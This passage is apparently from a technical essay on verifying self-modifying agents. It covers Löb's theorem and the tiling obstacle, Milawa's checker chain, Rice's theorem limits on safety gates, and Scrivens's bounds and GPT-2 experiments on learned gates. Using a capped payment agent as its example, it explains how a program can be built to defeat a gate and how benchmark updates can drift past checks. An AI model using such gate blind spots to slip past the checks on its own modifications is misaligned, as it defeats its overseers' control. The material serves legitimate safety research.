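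The proofs were further from completion. Steunebrink was still working on how to describe the rules of the virtual machine within a program running on it, which a Gödel machine needs for its hardware axioms. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually rely on the object of a proof staying the same while they run. Here the object would be a running program that contained the prover itself. He thought people would probably have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting such a machine, as parents and schools do with children, and couldn't just start it and leave it alone.

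This work does not seem to have produced a complete Gödel machine, and faster theorem provers might not be enough to produce one. Steunebrink mentioned a possible obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability.

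## Why an agent has trouble proving its successor safe

Löb's theorem, the obstacle Steunebrink mentioned, limits what an agent can prove about a successor that reasons the same way. It applies when a gate accepts any program that a certain logic proves safe. Proving that gate sound requires proving that whatever the logic proves safe really is safe, and the logic cannot prove this about itself. The theorem doesn't affect a gate that only checks for a line capping the payment, because ordinary reasoning about the programming language shows that such a gate is sound.

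### Löb's theorem

Let T be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or a stronger logic that contains it. Such a logic can reason about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode the string. Write □p for "T has a proof of p". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is then:

If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

If T proved □p → p for every p, it would prove false statements, even though the formula only means that p is true if T proves it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false, but T proves "if T proves the Riemann hypothesis, it is true". By Löb's theorem, T then proves the hypothesis, even though it is false.

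The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then p". Suppose T proves □p → p.

1. From the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → p).
2. T can reason about what follows from its own theorems, so it proves □L → (□□L → □p).
3. T can verify any proof it is given, so it proves □L → □□L. With step 2, this gives □L → □p.
4. Together with the assumption □p → p, this gives □L → p.
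5. But that is what L states, so T has proved L, and by step 3's reasoning it also proves □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves p.

If p is the false statement 0 = 1, then □p → p means that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Real programs search only for proofs up to some length, but a length limit doesn't remove the difficulty. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives a similar one from weaker assumptions about how efficiently the logic can check its own proofs. The bounded theorem can also help programs cooperate. If two copies of a program play a game, and each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the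 other will, then a short enough proof that both cooperate would make them both cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists if the length limit is large enough, so both do cooperate.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Suppose an agent A performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A considers a successor B, which uses the same logic and follows the same rule but searches for proofs much faster. A can't work out in advance everything B will do, since B would hardly be an improvement if A could. So A has to reason about all of B's possible actions at once.

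1. From B's code, A proves that B performs an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. To approve B, A has to prove that if B performs b, then b is safe.
3. Since A knows nothing else about b, it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if it also proves that b is safe.

If T proved the statement in step 3 for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including a payment of 5,000 units. If T is sound, it doesn't prove that statement, so A cannot approve B, even if B is an exact copy of A.

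None of this makes B dangerous. If the axioms of T are true, B's proofs are as reliable as A's. A person who believes the axioms can see this, but A cannot prove it in T.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that has the same problem when it only needs help with its work. It builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same logic, and the assistant reports that it has proved the condition under which the machine may act. The machine can conclude that the condition is provable, but not that it is true. It has to check the proof itself line by line, although it can already conclude that the check will succeed. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can never act on it.

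Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act whenever it proves that its condition for acting is provable. Suppose the machine may act if A(n) is true for every number n, and it has proved that each A(n) is provable. It cannot conclude that A(n) holds for all n, or even that this general statement is provable.

### The obstacle in the chocolate model

The chocolate model makes the obstacle easier to see. In it, a program wins if it accepts chocolate and all its possible descendants do too. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* lets the programs consult an oracle that reports what PA can prove, so the time needed to search for proofs doesn't matter.

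Program X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts a program Y as its successor exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that Y is a winner. If PA proves only true statements, X is a winner. Yet X refuses a copy of itself, because accepting it would require a PA proof that X is a winner. If X is a winner, then every program PA proves to be a winner is one, so PA would have to prove that too. The forum post *working through a small tiling result*, from May 2025, applies this to a program that refuses chocolate. For that program, "If PA proves that this program is a winner, it is one" amounts to "PA is consistent", which PA can't prove.

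An obvious repair is to have X accept Y if PA proves the sentence q: "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts its own copy, but it also accepts every other program. If PA proves q, X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, which is q. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □q → q, and by Löb's theorem it proves q for any program Y.

A better version of X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no program X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. By induction, X can't lose in any number of steps. X accepts itself, since it obviously can't lose in fewer steps than itself, and it accepts many modified versions too. A comment under the post gives a variant that accepts Y if PA proves that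 Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept.

*working through a small tiling result* changes what X has to prove. It defines a program as good if the program says yes to chocolate and PA can prove that every successor the program accepts is also good. If X accepts exactly the programs that PA proves good, then X is good almost by definition, and PA can prove it. But X still refuses some harmless successors, such as a program that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists. Approving that program would require PA to prove that its own theorems about what it can prove are true.

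None of these repaired programs proves in PA that it is a winner in the original sense. Each proves something weaker about itself, from which people who believe that PA is sound can conclude that it is a winner.

### Refusing, testing or going ahead

Suppose the payment agent has written a new gate that searches for safety proofs in the same logic, but ten times faster. It can't prove that the new gate accepts only safe programs. One of its three choices is to keep the old gate, which is safe but slow.

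The agent can also lower its standard and accept the new gate after, say, 10,000 successful tests. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of his work with Herreshoff, argues against relying on statistical tests for changes that could cause a catastrophe, because each change accepted this way adds its own chance of failure. If the axioms behind a proof are true, further proofs from them add no significant risk of such failures.

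*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* gives up exact self-verification and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. That may be the best an agent can do, but a badly chosen standard can fail completely. For example, an agent might try to extend "proved safe" slightly by counting an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. This makes "if T proves the action acceptable, it is acceptable" true by definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves every action acceptable.

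The agent can also install the new gate without a proof. That unchecked step changes the gate itself, so the safety proof no longer applies after it, even if the new gate is excellent. An agent that wants better gates will therefore keep finding changes it wants to make but can't certify.

Some readers of the announcement doubted that the obstacle matters. One argued that there are so many possible designs for self-improving AI that work on a single formal model is unlikely to be relevant to the one that gets built. Yudkowsky replied that a definite model at least lets people say precisely what it cannot do. The obstacle does apply only to agents that demand proofs, and most current systems accept a weaker standard.

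### Successors with weaker logics

A stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₁ be a logic T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that relies on proofs in T₀.

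According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. Starting with a logic that contains all the T's doesn't help, because the first successor must use some particular Tₙ, which leaves only n levels. Larger infinite hierarchies have the same problem, since every descent through them ends after finitely many steps.

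The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a hydra and new ones grow. Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove for each particular height of hydra that the player always wins, but it can't prove this in a single proof that covers all heights. Adding axioms that PA's theorems are true makes such a proof possible.

The limit may not matter much for the payment agent. If the agent starts with T₁₀₀₀₀ and replaces its gate once a day, the supply lasts more than 27 years, and ordinary changes to the payment program don't use it up. The objection is much stronger for an agent that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely.

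### Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a chain of trust that never ends. They considered a series of logics U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each of which assumes that whatever the next one proves is true. Without further restrictions, this is inconsistent. The logics all have the same form, so U₀ can show that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in U₁ when every index is raised by one. Since U₀ assumes that whatever U₁ proves is true, it can then prove that whatever U₀ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, U₀ can therefore prove any statement, including false ones.

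The solution lets Uₙ trust Uₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard form of set theory. U₀ can check this for any given n, so the trust never runs out in practice. But U₀ can't prove it for all n, so it can no longer convert all of its proofs. U₀ can also prove that if the condition held for every n, U₀ would be inconsistent, and it concludes that some n does encode a contradiction in ZF. An agent that reasoned in U₀ would therefore believe that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

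Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a constant κ to the logic, standing for an unspecified whole number. If κ is above 0, a proof of a statement allows the agent to believe the same statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The logic is consistent whatever number κ stands for, so people outside it can take κ to be as large as they like. But the agent's trust always depends on κ being above 0, and it's unclear what κ would mean to an agent that held these beliefs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

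### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver adds a predicate to arithmetic that marks a sentence as assertible, meaning that the sentence has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer from a sentence A that A is assertible. It has no general rule for inferring A from the fact that A is assertible, because adopting such a rule would mean accepting every proof as sound, including proofs that use the rule itself.

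Another axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The system can then show, line by line, that every step in any of its proofs is assertible. It therefore proves, in a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

This is enough for the machine with the assistant, because the machine's condition is assertible if the assistant has proved it in this system. If the machine has shown that each instance A(n) is provable, then each instance is assertible, and a further axiom makes "A(n) for every n" assertible too.

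The machine still can't get from "assertible" to "true", so its designers have to let it act on conditions that are merely assertible. Weaver gives them good reason to do so by proving that, if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. But he proves this outside the system, so the machine relies on its designers' judgement. The designers must also reason about assertibility without the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false.

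### Beliefs that escape the theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines which logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's theorem. He finds that a logic does so when four conditions hold together: the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves; it believes all theorems of its logic; it believes what follows from its beliefs by simple inference; and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

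The most common logic of belief, KD45, meets these conditions for such an agent and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent can then prove "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", since the first half is always false. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach presents two logics that avoid this. He argues for removing one of the troublesome axioms rather than ruling out sentences that refer to themselves, because people can reason about such sentences. The obvious axiom to remove is the one by which an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

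This seems less helpful for a gate that relies on proofs. If PA proves a statement, a finite calculation confirms the proof, and PA can carry out that calculation. A designer can't change this by choosing a different logic of belief.

Another way around the problem is to use probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013) showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, provided that it never knows them exactly. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies between a and b. For example, it must give the sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 0.5" a probability of exactly 0.5. If it gave 0.4, it would be certain that the sentence was true and would have to give it 1, while at 0.6 it would be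 certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it 0. At 0.5, it can't tell whether the probability is just below 0.5 or not. Demski and colleagues point out that no computer could feasibly carry out this method.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that revise their conclusions when given new arguments. Evidence that a good argument for some claim exists could change an estimate before anyone produces the argument. It seems plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't appear to apply to conclusions that remain open to revision.

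A comment under *working through a small tiling result* suggests accepting a successor if a proof shows that each generation's chance of failure is small enough to keep the total chance small. The reply is that someone would still have to explain why the probabilities are sensible about safety in particular. An agent that assigns a tiny probability to every disaster could approve any successor.

### Tiling by expected utility

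Demski and colleagues avoid Löb's theorem by studying agents that maximise expected utility instead of proving that their actions are safe. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, and a property of the agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

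One version of the theory has the agent choose its responses to all possible observations at once. If the world rewards the agent's outward behaviour and not how it produces that behaviour, a self-modifying policy does no better than one that simply behaves the same way from the start. This result needs no other assumption. But the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

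In the other version, the agent chooses each response when its turn comes, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, loses its memory, and has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too. The theorem for this version therefore needs more assumptions.

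| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fairness | a self-modification is worth as much as the same outward action plus already having the new response |
| Limited self-modification | each modification changes the response to one other observation and can't force more modifications |
| Faith in the best choice | the agent values "whatever I will find best" at least as highly as the best option really deserves |
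| Coordination | the best response to one observation stays the best, given a good response to the other |
| Self-knowledge | the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, but need not know which action results |

The proof compares modifying the agent with leaving it unchanged. By the fairness assumption, a self-modification is worth as much as an ordinary action with one later response fixed in advance. Fixing the best possible response would be worth at least as much. By the assumption of faith in the best choice, leaving the agent to choose the best response when the time comes is worth at least as much as fixing it in advance. The last two assumptions allow the agent to expect that it will choose this way without modifying itself, so it never strictly prefers self-modification.

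Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. The assumption about the best choice is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also doesn't rule out modifications to which the agent is indifferent. In their model, every self-modification is certain to work and comes with a known list of the responses it changes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an unexamined script, and neither does that of Everitt and colleagues.

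*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about the best choice. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than leaving things alone by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof don't amplify the error. For an agent that learns, the average error over time tends to zero under further assumptions, such as that the agent's response to one observation tells it nothing about its response to another. That assumption is unnecessary if the agent accepts a requirement to explore its environment, but exploring could itself be risky for an agent that must never make a large payment.

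An average error that tends to zero is also much weaker than a safety invariant. Suppose the error is 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and all later square numbers, and 0 otherwise. After a million steps, the average error is only 0.001, but the agent has been badly wrong 1,000 times. It will keep making such errors forever, though less and less often, and one of them could make it remove its payment cap.

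Demski has since been preparing another tiling theorem. In *coherent care* he defends updateless decision theory but acknowledges a real drawback, which is that someone has to supply the agent's starting beliefs. *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from the research programme MATS, describes the problem of when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. This problem is closer to the situation of real agents, and the existing theorems don't solve it.

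### A checker that never changes

A much simpler way around the obstacle is for the engineers to install a fixed proof checker and require a separate proof for every new payment program. The agent then only has to prove that each program never pays more than 100, and the checker checks that proof line by line. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't have to prove that everything its logic proves safe is safe. The engineers decide at the start to trust the logic and the checker, and the agent never needs to justify that decision.

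This works well for the payment agent, since most changes that would improve it are changes to the payment program. The usual objection is that the checker can never be improved. The old checker would have to approve any replacement, such as one that is faster or accepts shorter proofs, and a proof that the new checker accepts only safe programs runs into the same obstacle. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also requires a separate proof for each rewrite, but it doesn't avoid the obstacle this way because a rewrite may replace the checker.

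### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctoral thesis of 2009, shows that this objection is only partly right. It starts with a small proof checker, Level 1, that accepts only very simple steps of reasoning. Proofs made of such steps can become enormous. Davis therefore wrote ten more checkers, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before, up to Level 11. Milawa installs a new checker only after the current one has accepted a proof of the following statement:

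For every statement φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a Level 1 proof.

Davis calls this property fidelity. It means only that whatever is provable with large steps is also provable with small ones. This differs from the statement that Löb's theorem rules out, "if φ is provable, then φ is true", because fidelity has provability on both sides. To prove fidelity, one shows how to break each kind of large step into small steps, without having to settle whether the Level 1 axioms are true. For example, a step that simplifies a formula in a thousand places becomes a long series of single simplifications.

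This relative soundness is enough because people need to trust Level 1 only once. Suppose Level 1 proves only true statements. Then the fidelity theorem it checked for Level 2 is true, so Level 2 accepts only statements that Level 1 can prove, which are true. The fidelity theorem that Level 2 checked for Level 3 is therefore true, and so on up to Level 11. This is another proof by induction, with the invariant that the current checker accepts only what Level 1 could prove. Later, Davis and Magnus Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove Milawa's original checker sound, down to the machine code that runs it. The support for Level 1 came from outside Milawa, as Löb's theorem requires.

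The payment agent could replace its gate in the same way. It has to prove that the faster gate accepts a program only if that program has a safety proof in the old gate's logic, not that every program the faster gate accepts is safe. The repaired programs in the chocolate model use the same idea when they compare a successor with themselves instead of proving outright that it is a winner.

The agent can't use this method to expand the set of statements it can prove. If the bank introduces a new interface and the agent needs a new axiom to describe it, no fidelity proof will justify the axiom, and someone outside has to decide whether it is true. The same applies to adopting a stronger logic. If one of the original axioms is false, every later checker inherits the mistake.

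Davis also ran Level 11 before anyone had verified it, using it to find the proofs of fidelity for all the levels, including its own. He then had these proofs translated so that Level 1 could check the one for Level 2, Level 2 the one for Level 3, and so on. A fault in Level 11 could have produced a bad proof, but the lower levels would have rejected it. As with the Gödel machine's proof techniques, this works only if the unproved program has no other way to change the checker.

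## What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

Milawa's checkers only confirm proofs that something else has found. No gate can go further and determine, for every payment program, with or without a proof, whether the program could ever pay more than 100 units. Unlike the obstacle from Löb's theorem, this limit applies even if the gate never has to approve another gate.

### Rice's theorem and the payment limit

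Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. This is known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a gate can check whether a program has more than 100 lines.

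No gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete for the payment limit. Given any program M, we can write a payment program that first runs M and then orders a payment of 5,000 units, which is over the limit, regardless of the invoice. This payment program is unsafe if M finishes and safe otherwise, because it then pays nobody. A gate that always finished and always judged such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

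### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues prove a similar result about improvements by constructing a program on which the gate fails. In their proof, a program scores 1 if it finishes on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate V(p, q) should accept the candidate q exactly when q scores higher than the current program p.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that computes V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate V accepts q and 1 if V rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text like this. V always finishes, so it must either accept or reject q. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has missed an improvement, so V isn't complete.

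A payment program could likewise run the gate on its own text, then pay 5,000 if the gate accepts it and at most 100 otherwise. The simple gate that requires a capping line before the payment instruction would reject this program. The program would then be safe, so the rejection would be a harmless mistake.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. They also show that an easier task is impossible. Instead of judging every candidate, a procedure only has to return one improvement from a list if the list contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. That code can fill the list with copies of p and one special candidate, which outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't. The procedure is therefore wrong to pick the special candidate, but misses the only improvement if it doesn't.

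### Random and hidden gates

Making the gate unpredictable does not defeat such programs if the gate finishes whatever its coin tosses show. Suppose such a gate gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. An ordinary program could then work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

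Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists, so the guarantee is still false even if nobody finds it. Moser and colleagues add that the proposer can infer something about the gate from each decision to accept or reject, so it may learn to predict the gate without seeing the code. The guarantee also fails for a gate with a memory of earlier candidates, since some program defeats it in each of its possible states.

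The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's answer, because that answer isn't the output of an algorithm that always finishes. How reliable the person is remains an open question.

### What a sound gate has to miss

A gate can be sound, accepting only safe programs, or complete, accepting every safe program, but it cannot be both. The gate that looks for a capping line is sound, and so is one that accepts a program only if it comes with a safety proof in a logic that proves nothing false. Every sound gate that always finishes still rejects infinitely many safe programs.

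Any sound gate misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, one could list them in advance and accept any program that passes the gate or is on the list. The result would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible. Moser and colleagues show that even the weaker task of listing all true improvements is impossible, so a gate that relies on proofs also misses infinitely many improvements.

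The payment agent's gate rejects many safe programs but hardly any useful behaviour, because the agent can add a capping line to any safe program without changing a single payment. No such line exists for a property like "better than the current program", so a gate that demands proof of improvement may reject changes that have no equivalent the gate would accept.

### What a time limit restores

Both guarantees hold again if the gate only has to test programs for a limited time. In Moser and colleagues' version, a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate generates a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit on each, runs them all for up to T steps, and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. It never returns a program that fails to improve this limited score, and if all the proposals arrive in time, it never misses an improvement among them.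 The program that does the opposite of what the gate predicts is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

The limits can vary, but the gate must be able to calculate them in advance. A test that involves an environment needs a limit on its length, a finite number of possible actions and observations, exactly computable probabilities and rewards, and a limit on the agent's computing time at each step.

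The gate's guarantee covers only what a program does within the test's time limit. If the gate runs a payment program for one second per invoice, a program that waits two seconds and then pays 5,000 passes the test. The engineers can close this gap by also stopping the program after one second in actual use. The test then covers everything the program can do with that invoice.

An automatic gate has to cover every possible invoice, but a 1,000-bit invoice can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many to try. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point with chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He also shows that an algorithm can in principle check a safety condition on one finite system, but no algorithm can check every such condition across finite systems of all sizes.

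### A rising score and a falling one

A time limit also allows drift without any trickery. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each update makes one task faster and breaks another. With six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, the series looks like this.

| Program | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
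| After update 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts each update because the measured score rises by 1 every time, which meets its standard. But the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as at the start. The gate can't detect this loss because it counts slow correct answers as failures, the same as wrong answers.

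Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would show that the original program solves all six tasks. The engineers would need to have kept that program, or at least its score. If slow answers were worthless to the user, the measured score would be the true one and there would be no drift.

Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar failure with a growing set of tests. At stage t, the gate tests inputs 0 to t, and the system answers these correctly but gets every later input wrong. It therefore passes every test at every stage while still being wrong on infinitely many inputs. The same method defeats any gate that checks only outputs on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance.

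Gumbau Mezquita concludes that every verifier that finishes must have such a blind spot. That seems too strong, because a gate can also inspect the program's code. An inspection that finds the capping line provides information about the payment on every possible invoice without testing any of them.

An update that raises a benchmark score has been checked, but not for the property in the invariant. In a safety proof for the payment limit, installing that update is therefore as much an unchecked step as running the helper script.

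### Gates that learn from examples

Many gates are trained on examples to tell safe changes from unsafe ones, and their designers accept some risk of error. Arsenios Scrivens analyses such gates in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, where each modification is a list of numbers, such as new weights for a model. A slow, reliable test could determine whether a modification is safe, but the gate classifies it quickly from some of its features.

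Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate at step n, the probability that it accepts a modification given that the modification is unsafe. Let aₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is limited, and the sum of the aₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops changing.

These requirements conflict if safe and unsafe modifications overlap, meaning that any set of features a safe modification can have with positive probability is also possible for an unsafe one. The gate then can't accept any safe modifications without sometimes accepting unsafe ones. Let ρ(x) be how many times likelier the features x are among safe modifications than among unsafe ones. If A is the set of features that the gate accepts and P⁻ is the distribution of features among unsafe modifications, then

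aₙ = ∫_A ρ dP⁻ ≤ (∫ ρ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · δₙ^(1−1/α) for any α above 1.

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, gives the bound aₙ ≤ Cδₙ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α. So as the false acceptance rate δₙ approaches zero, the rate of useful acceptances aₙ must also approach zero.

For example, suppose the gate's decision depends on one number, whose values follow one bell curve for safe modifications and another for unsafe ones, with the centres one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, the bound is aₙ ≤ 2.72 · δₙ^(2/3). If δₙ falls as 0.01/n², the aₙ sum to at most about 0.45, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average in an infinite run.

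The bound only rules out a gate that meets both requirements when the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and p must be large enough if the two distributions differ greatly in their extremes. If the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the risks still sum to a finite total, but a gate may be able to meet both requirements.

### A million proposals

For a finite number of steps, Scrivens calculates the most that any such gate could achieve. With two bell curves a distance Δ apart, the best gate accepts everything on the safe side of a threshold. Its rates satisfy

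a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It does best by spreading the risk evenly over all steps.

Suppose there are a million steps, the false acceptance rates are allowed to total 1, and Δ is 1. Divided equally, that total gives each step δ = 0.000001, so a = Φ(−4.75 + 1), or about 0.000087. Over a million steps, that means about 87 accepted improvements. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a sound verifier, a figure that assumes the verifier accepts half of all safe modifications.

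The calculation counts every safe modification as an "improvement," whether or not it makes the system better. The figure of 87 assumes that every proposal is safe, while the budget of 1 is the expected number of false acceptances if every proposal is unsafe. If half are safe, the gate accepts about 44 safe modifications and an average of 0.5 unsafe ones.

A budget of 1 is also a large risk, because a finite sum only makes the chance of no failure greater than zero. If all million proposals are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts none of them is about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires cutting the budget to about 0.01. By the same formula, the gate can then accept only about 2 safe modifications in a million steps.

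If the gate's false acceptance probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability one it makes only finitely many false acceptances. This is little reassurance when engineers cannot undo a mistake. One accepted modification may make a payment that nobody can recover, or switch off the gate, after which the original gate's false acceptance rate is irrelevant.

### A verifier with a safe neighbourhood

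Scrivens contrasts these gates with a verifier that accepts only small changes to a system known to be safe. Suppose a controller keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed set of test journeys, and that changing the controller's parameters by a distance x never moves the robot's path by more than Lx. Then any controller whose parameters are less than m/L from the original's also avoids the obstacles on those journeys. The verifier measures this distance and accepts any controller within the limit.

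If L is correct, the false acceptance rate is exactly zero. The verifier can also accept infinitely many changes, so it meets both of Scrivens's requirements. But those changes all lie in the same small ball. To accept changes outside it, the engineers have to test a new centre with the slow method and work out a new radius.

The mathematics doesn't show that a verifying gate beats a learned one when both use the same information. The verifier accepts a ball that contains safe modifications and no unsafe ones, which the overlap assumption rules out. A learned gate that accepted exactly the same ball would also have an error rate of zero. The advantage of verification is that it gives a reason to believe a region contains no unsafe modifications, while a finite set of examples can't rule out an unsafe one between them.

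### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by adding 147,456 new parameters and training only those for 30 steps. A modified model counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. This tests competence rather than safety in any ordinary sense.

To estimate L, Scrivens measured how perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, which gave 0.168. All 50 random modifications inside a ball of radius 2.53 were safe. Scrivens reports an acceptance rate of 35.2% for safe modifications.

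The radius of 2.53 comes from a cap, which Scrivens set at half the length of the vector of trained numbers. The margin m was 16.31, so the estimate of L alone would have given a radius m/L of about 97. Of 100 modifications outside the ball, 92 were also safe, so the ball's edge was far from a general boundary between safe and unsafe. The 8 unsafe ones were all more than 1.5 radii, or about 3.8, from the centre. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of L was too low, and the uncapped ball would have contained unsafe models.

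Fifty successes out of 50 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The zero false acceptance rate therefore depends on L being right, which random probes can't establish because they may miss a steeper direction.

### Experiments with learned gates

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested both kinds of gate on a neural controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19% of random changes to a safe controller left it safe. Over 500 steps, a small neural network trained once on 200 examples accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another network, retrained on new data as it arrived, accepted only 2% of unsafe changes and 1% of safe ones, because it soon rejected everything.

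Scrivens reports that none of the 18 configurations of learned gates in this experiment met both requirements. One of them, a deep network, classified all its training examples correctly but later accepted many unsafe changes. Five types of gate also failed on each of three standard simulated robots. On one of these, HalfCheetah, all five were more likely to accept an unsafe change than a safe one, and four accepted unsafe changes at a total rate of 166 or more.

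Safe and unsafe changes were very hard to tell apart on the three robots, with separations between 0.059 and 0.091. At 0.09, the formula for a million steps gives fewer than 2 accepted safe changes rather than 87. Scrivens also generated artificial data with separations of up to 2. On this data, the best gate accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts this as a failure because a constant false acceptance rate has an infinite sum. But any gate with a fixed threshold and some errors fails this test, so the experiment provides little evidence about gates that become stricter over time.

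The ball verifier accepted all 500 changes it was given to the 240-parameter controller, and all were safe. But a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well on them. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than those used to test the learned gates (typically 0.00033 per parameter instead of 0.01). A typical change of the original size would land about 21 times the ball's radius from its centre, so the verifier would reject nearly all such changes. When Scrivens ran it on changes of that size, it accepted none.

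Some of the verifier's results are stronger. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated upper limits on L instead of estimating them, so the guarantee doesn't depend on random probes, though it still covers only the tested journeys. The balls were tiny, with a radius of 0.00003 for the largest controller. On a simulated robot arm, Scrivens also moved through a chain of ten balls, testing a new centre after each one, and raised the reward by 4.31 without a detected failure.

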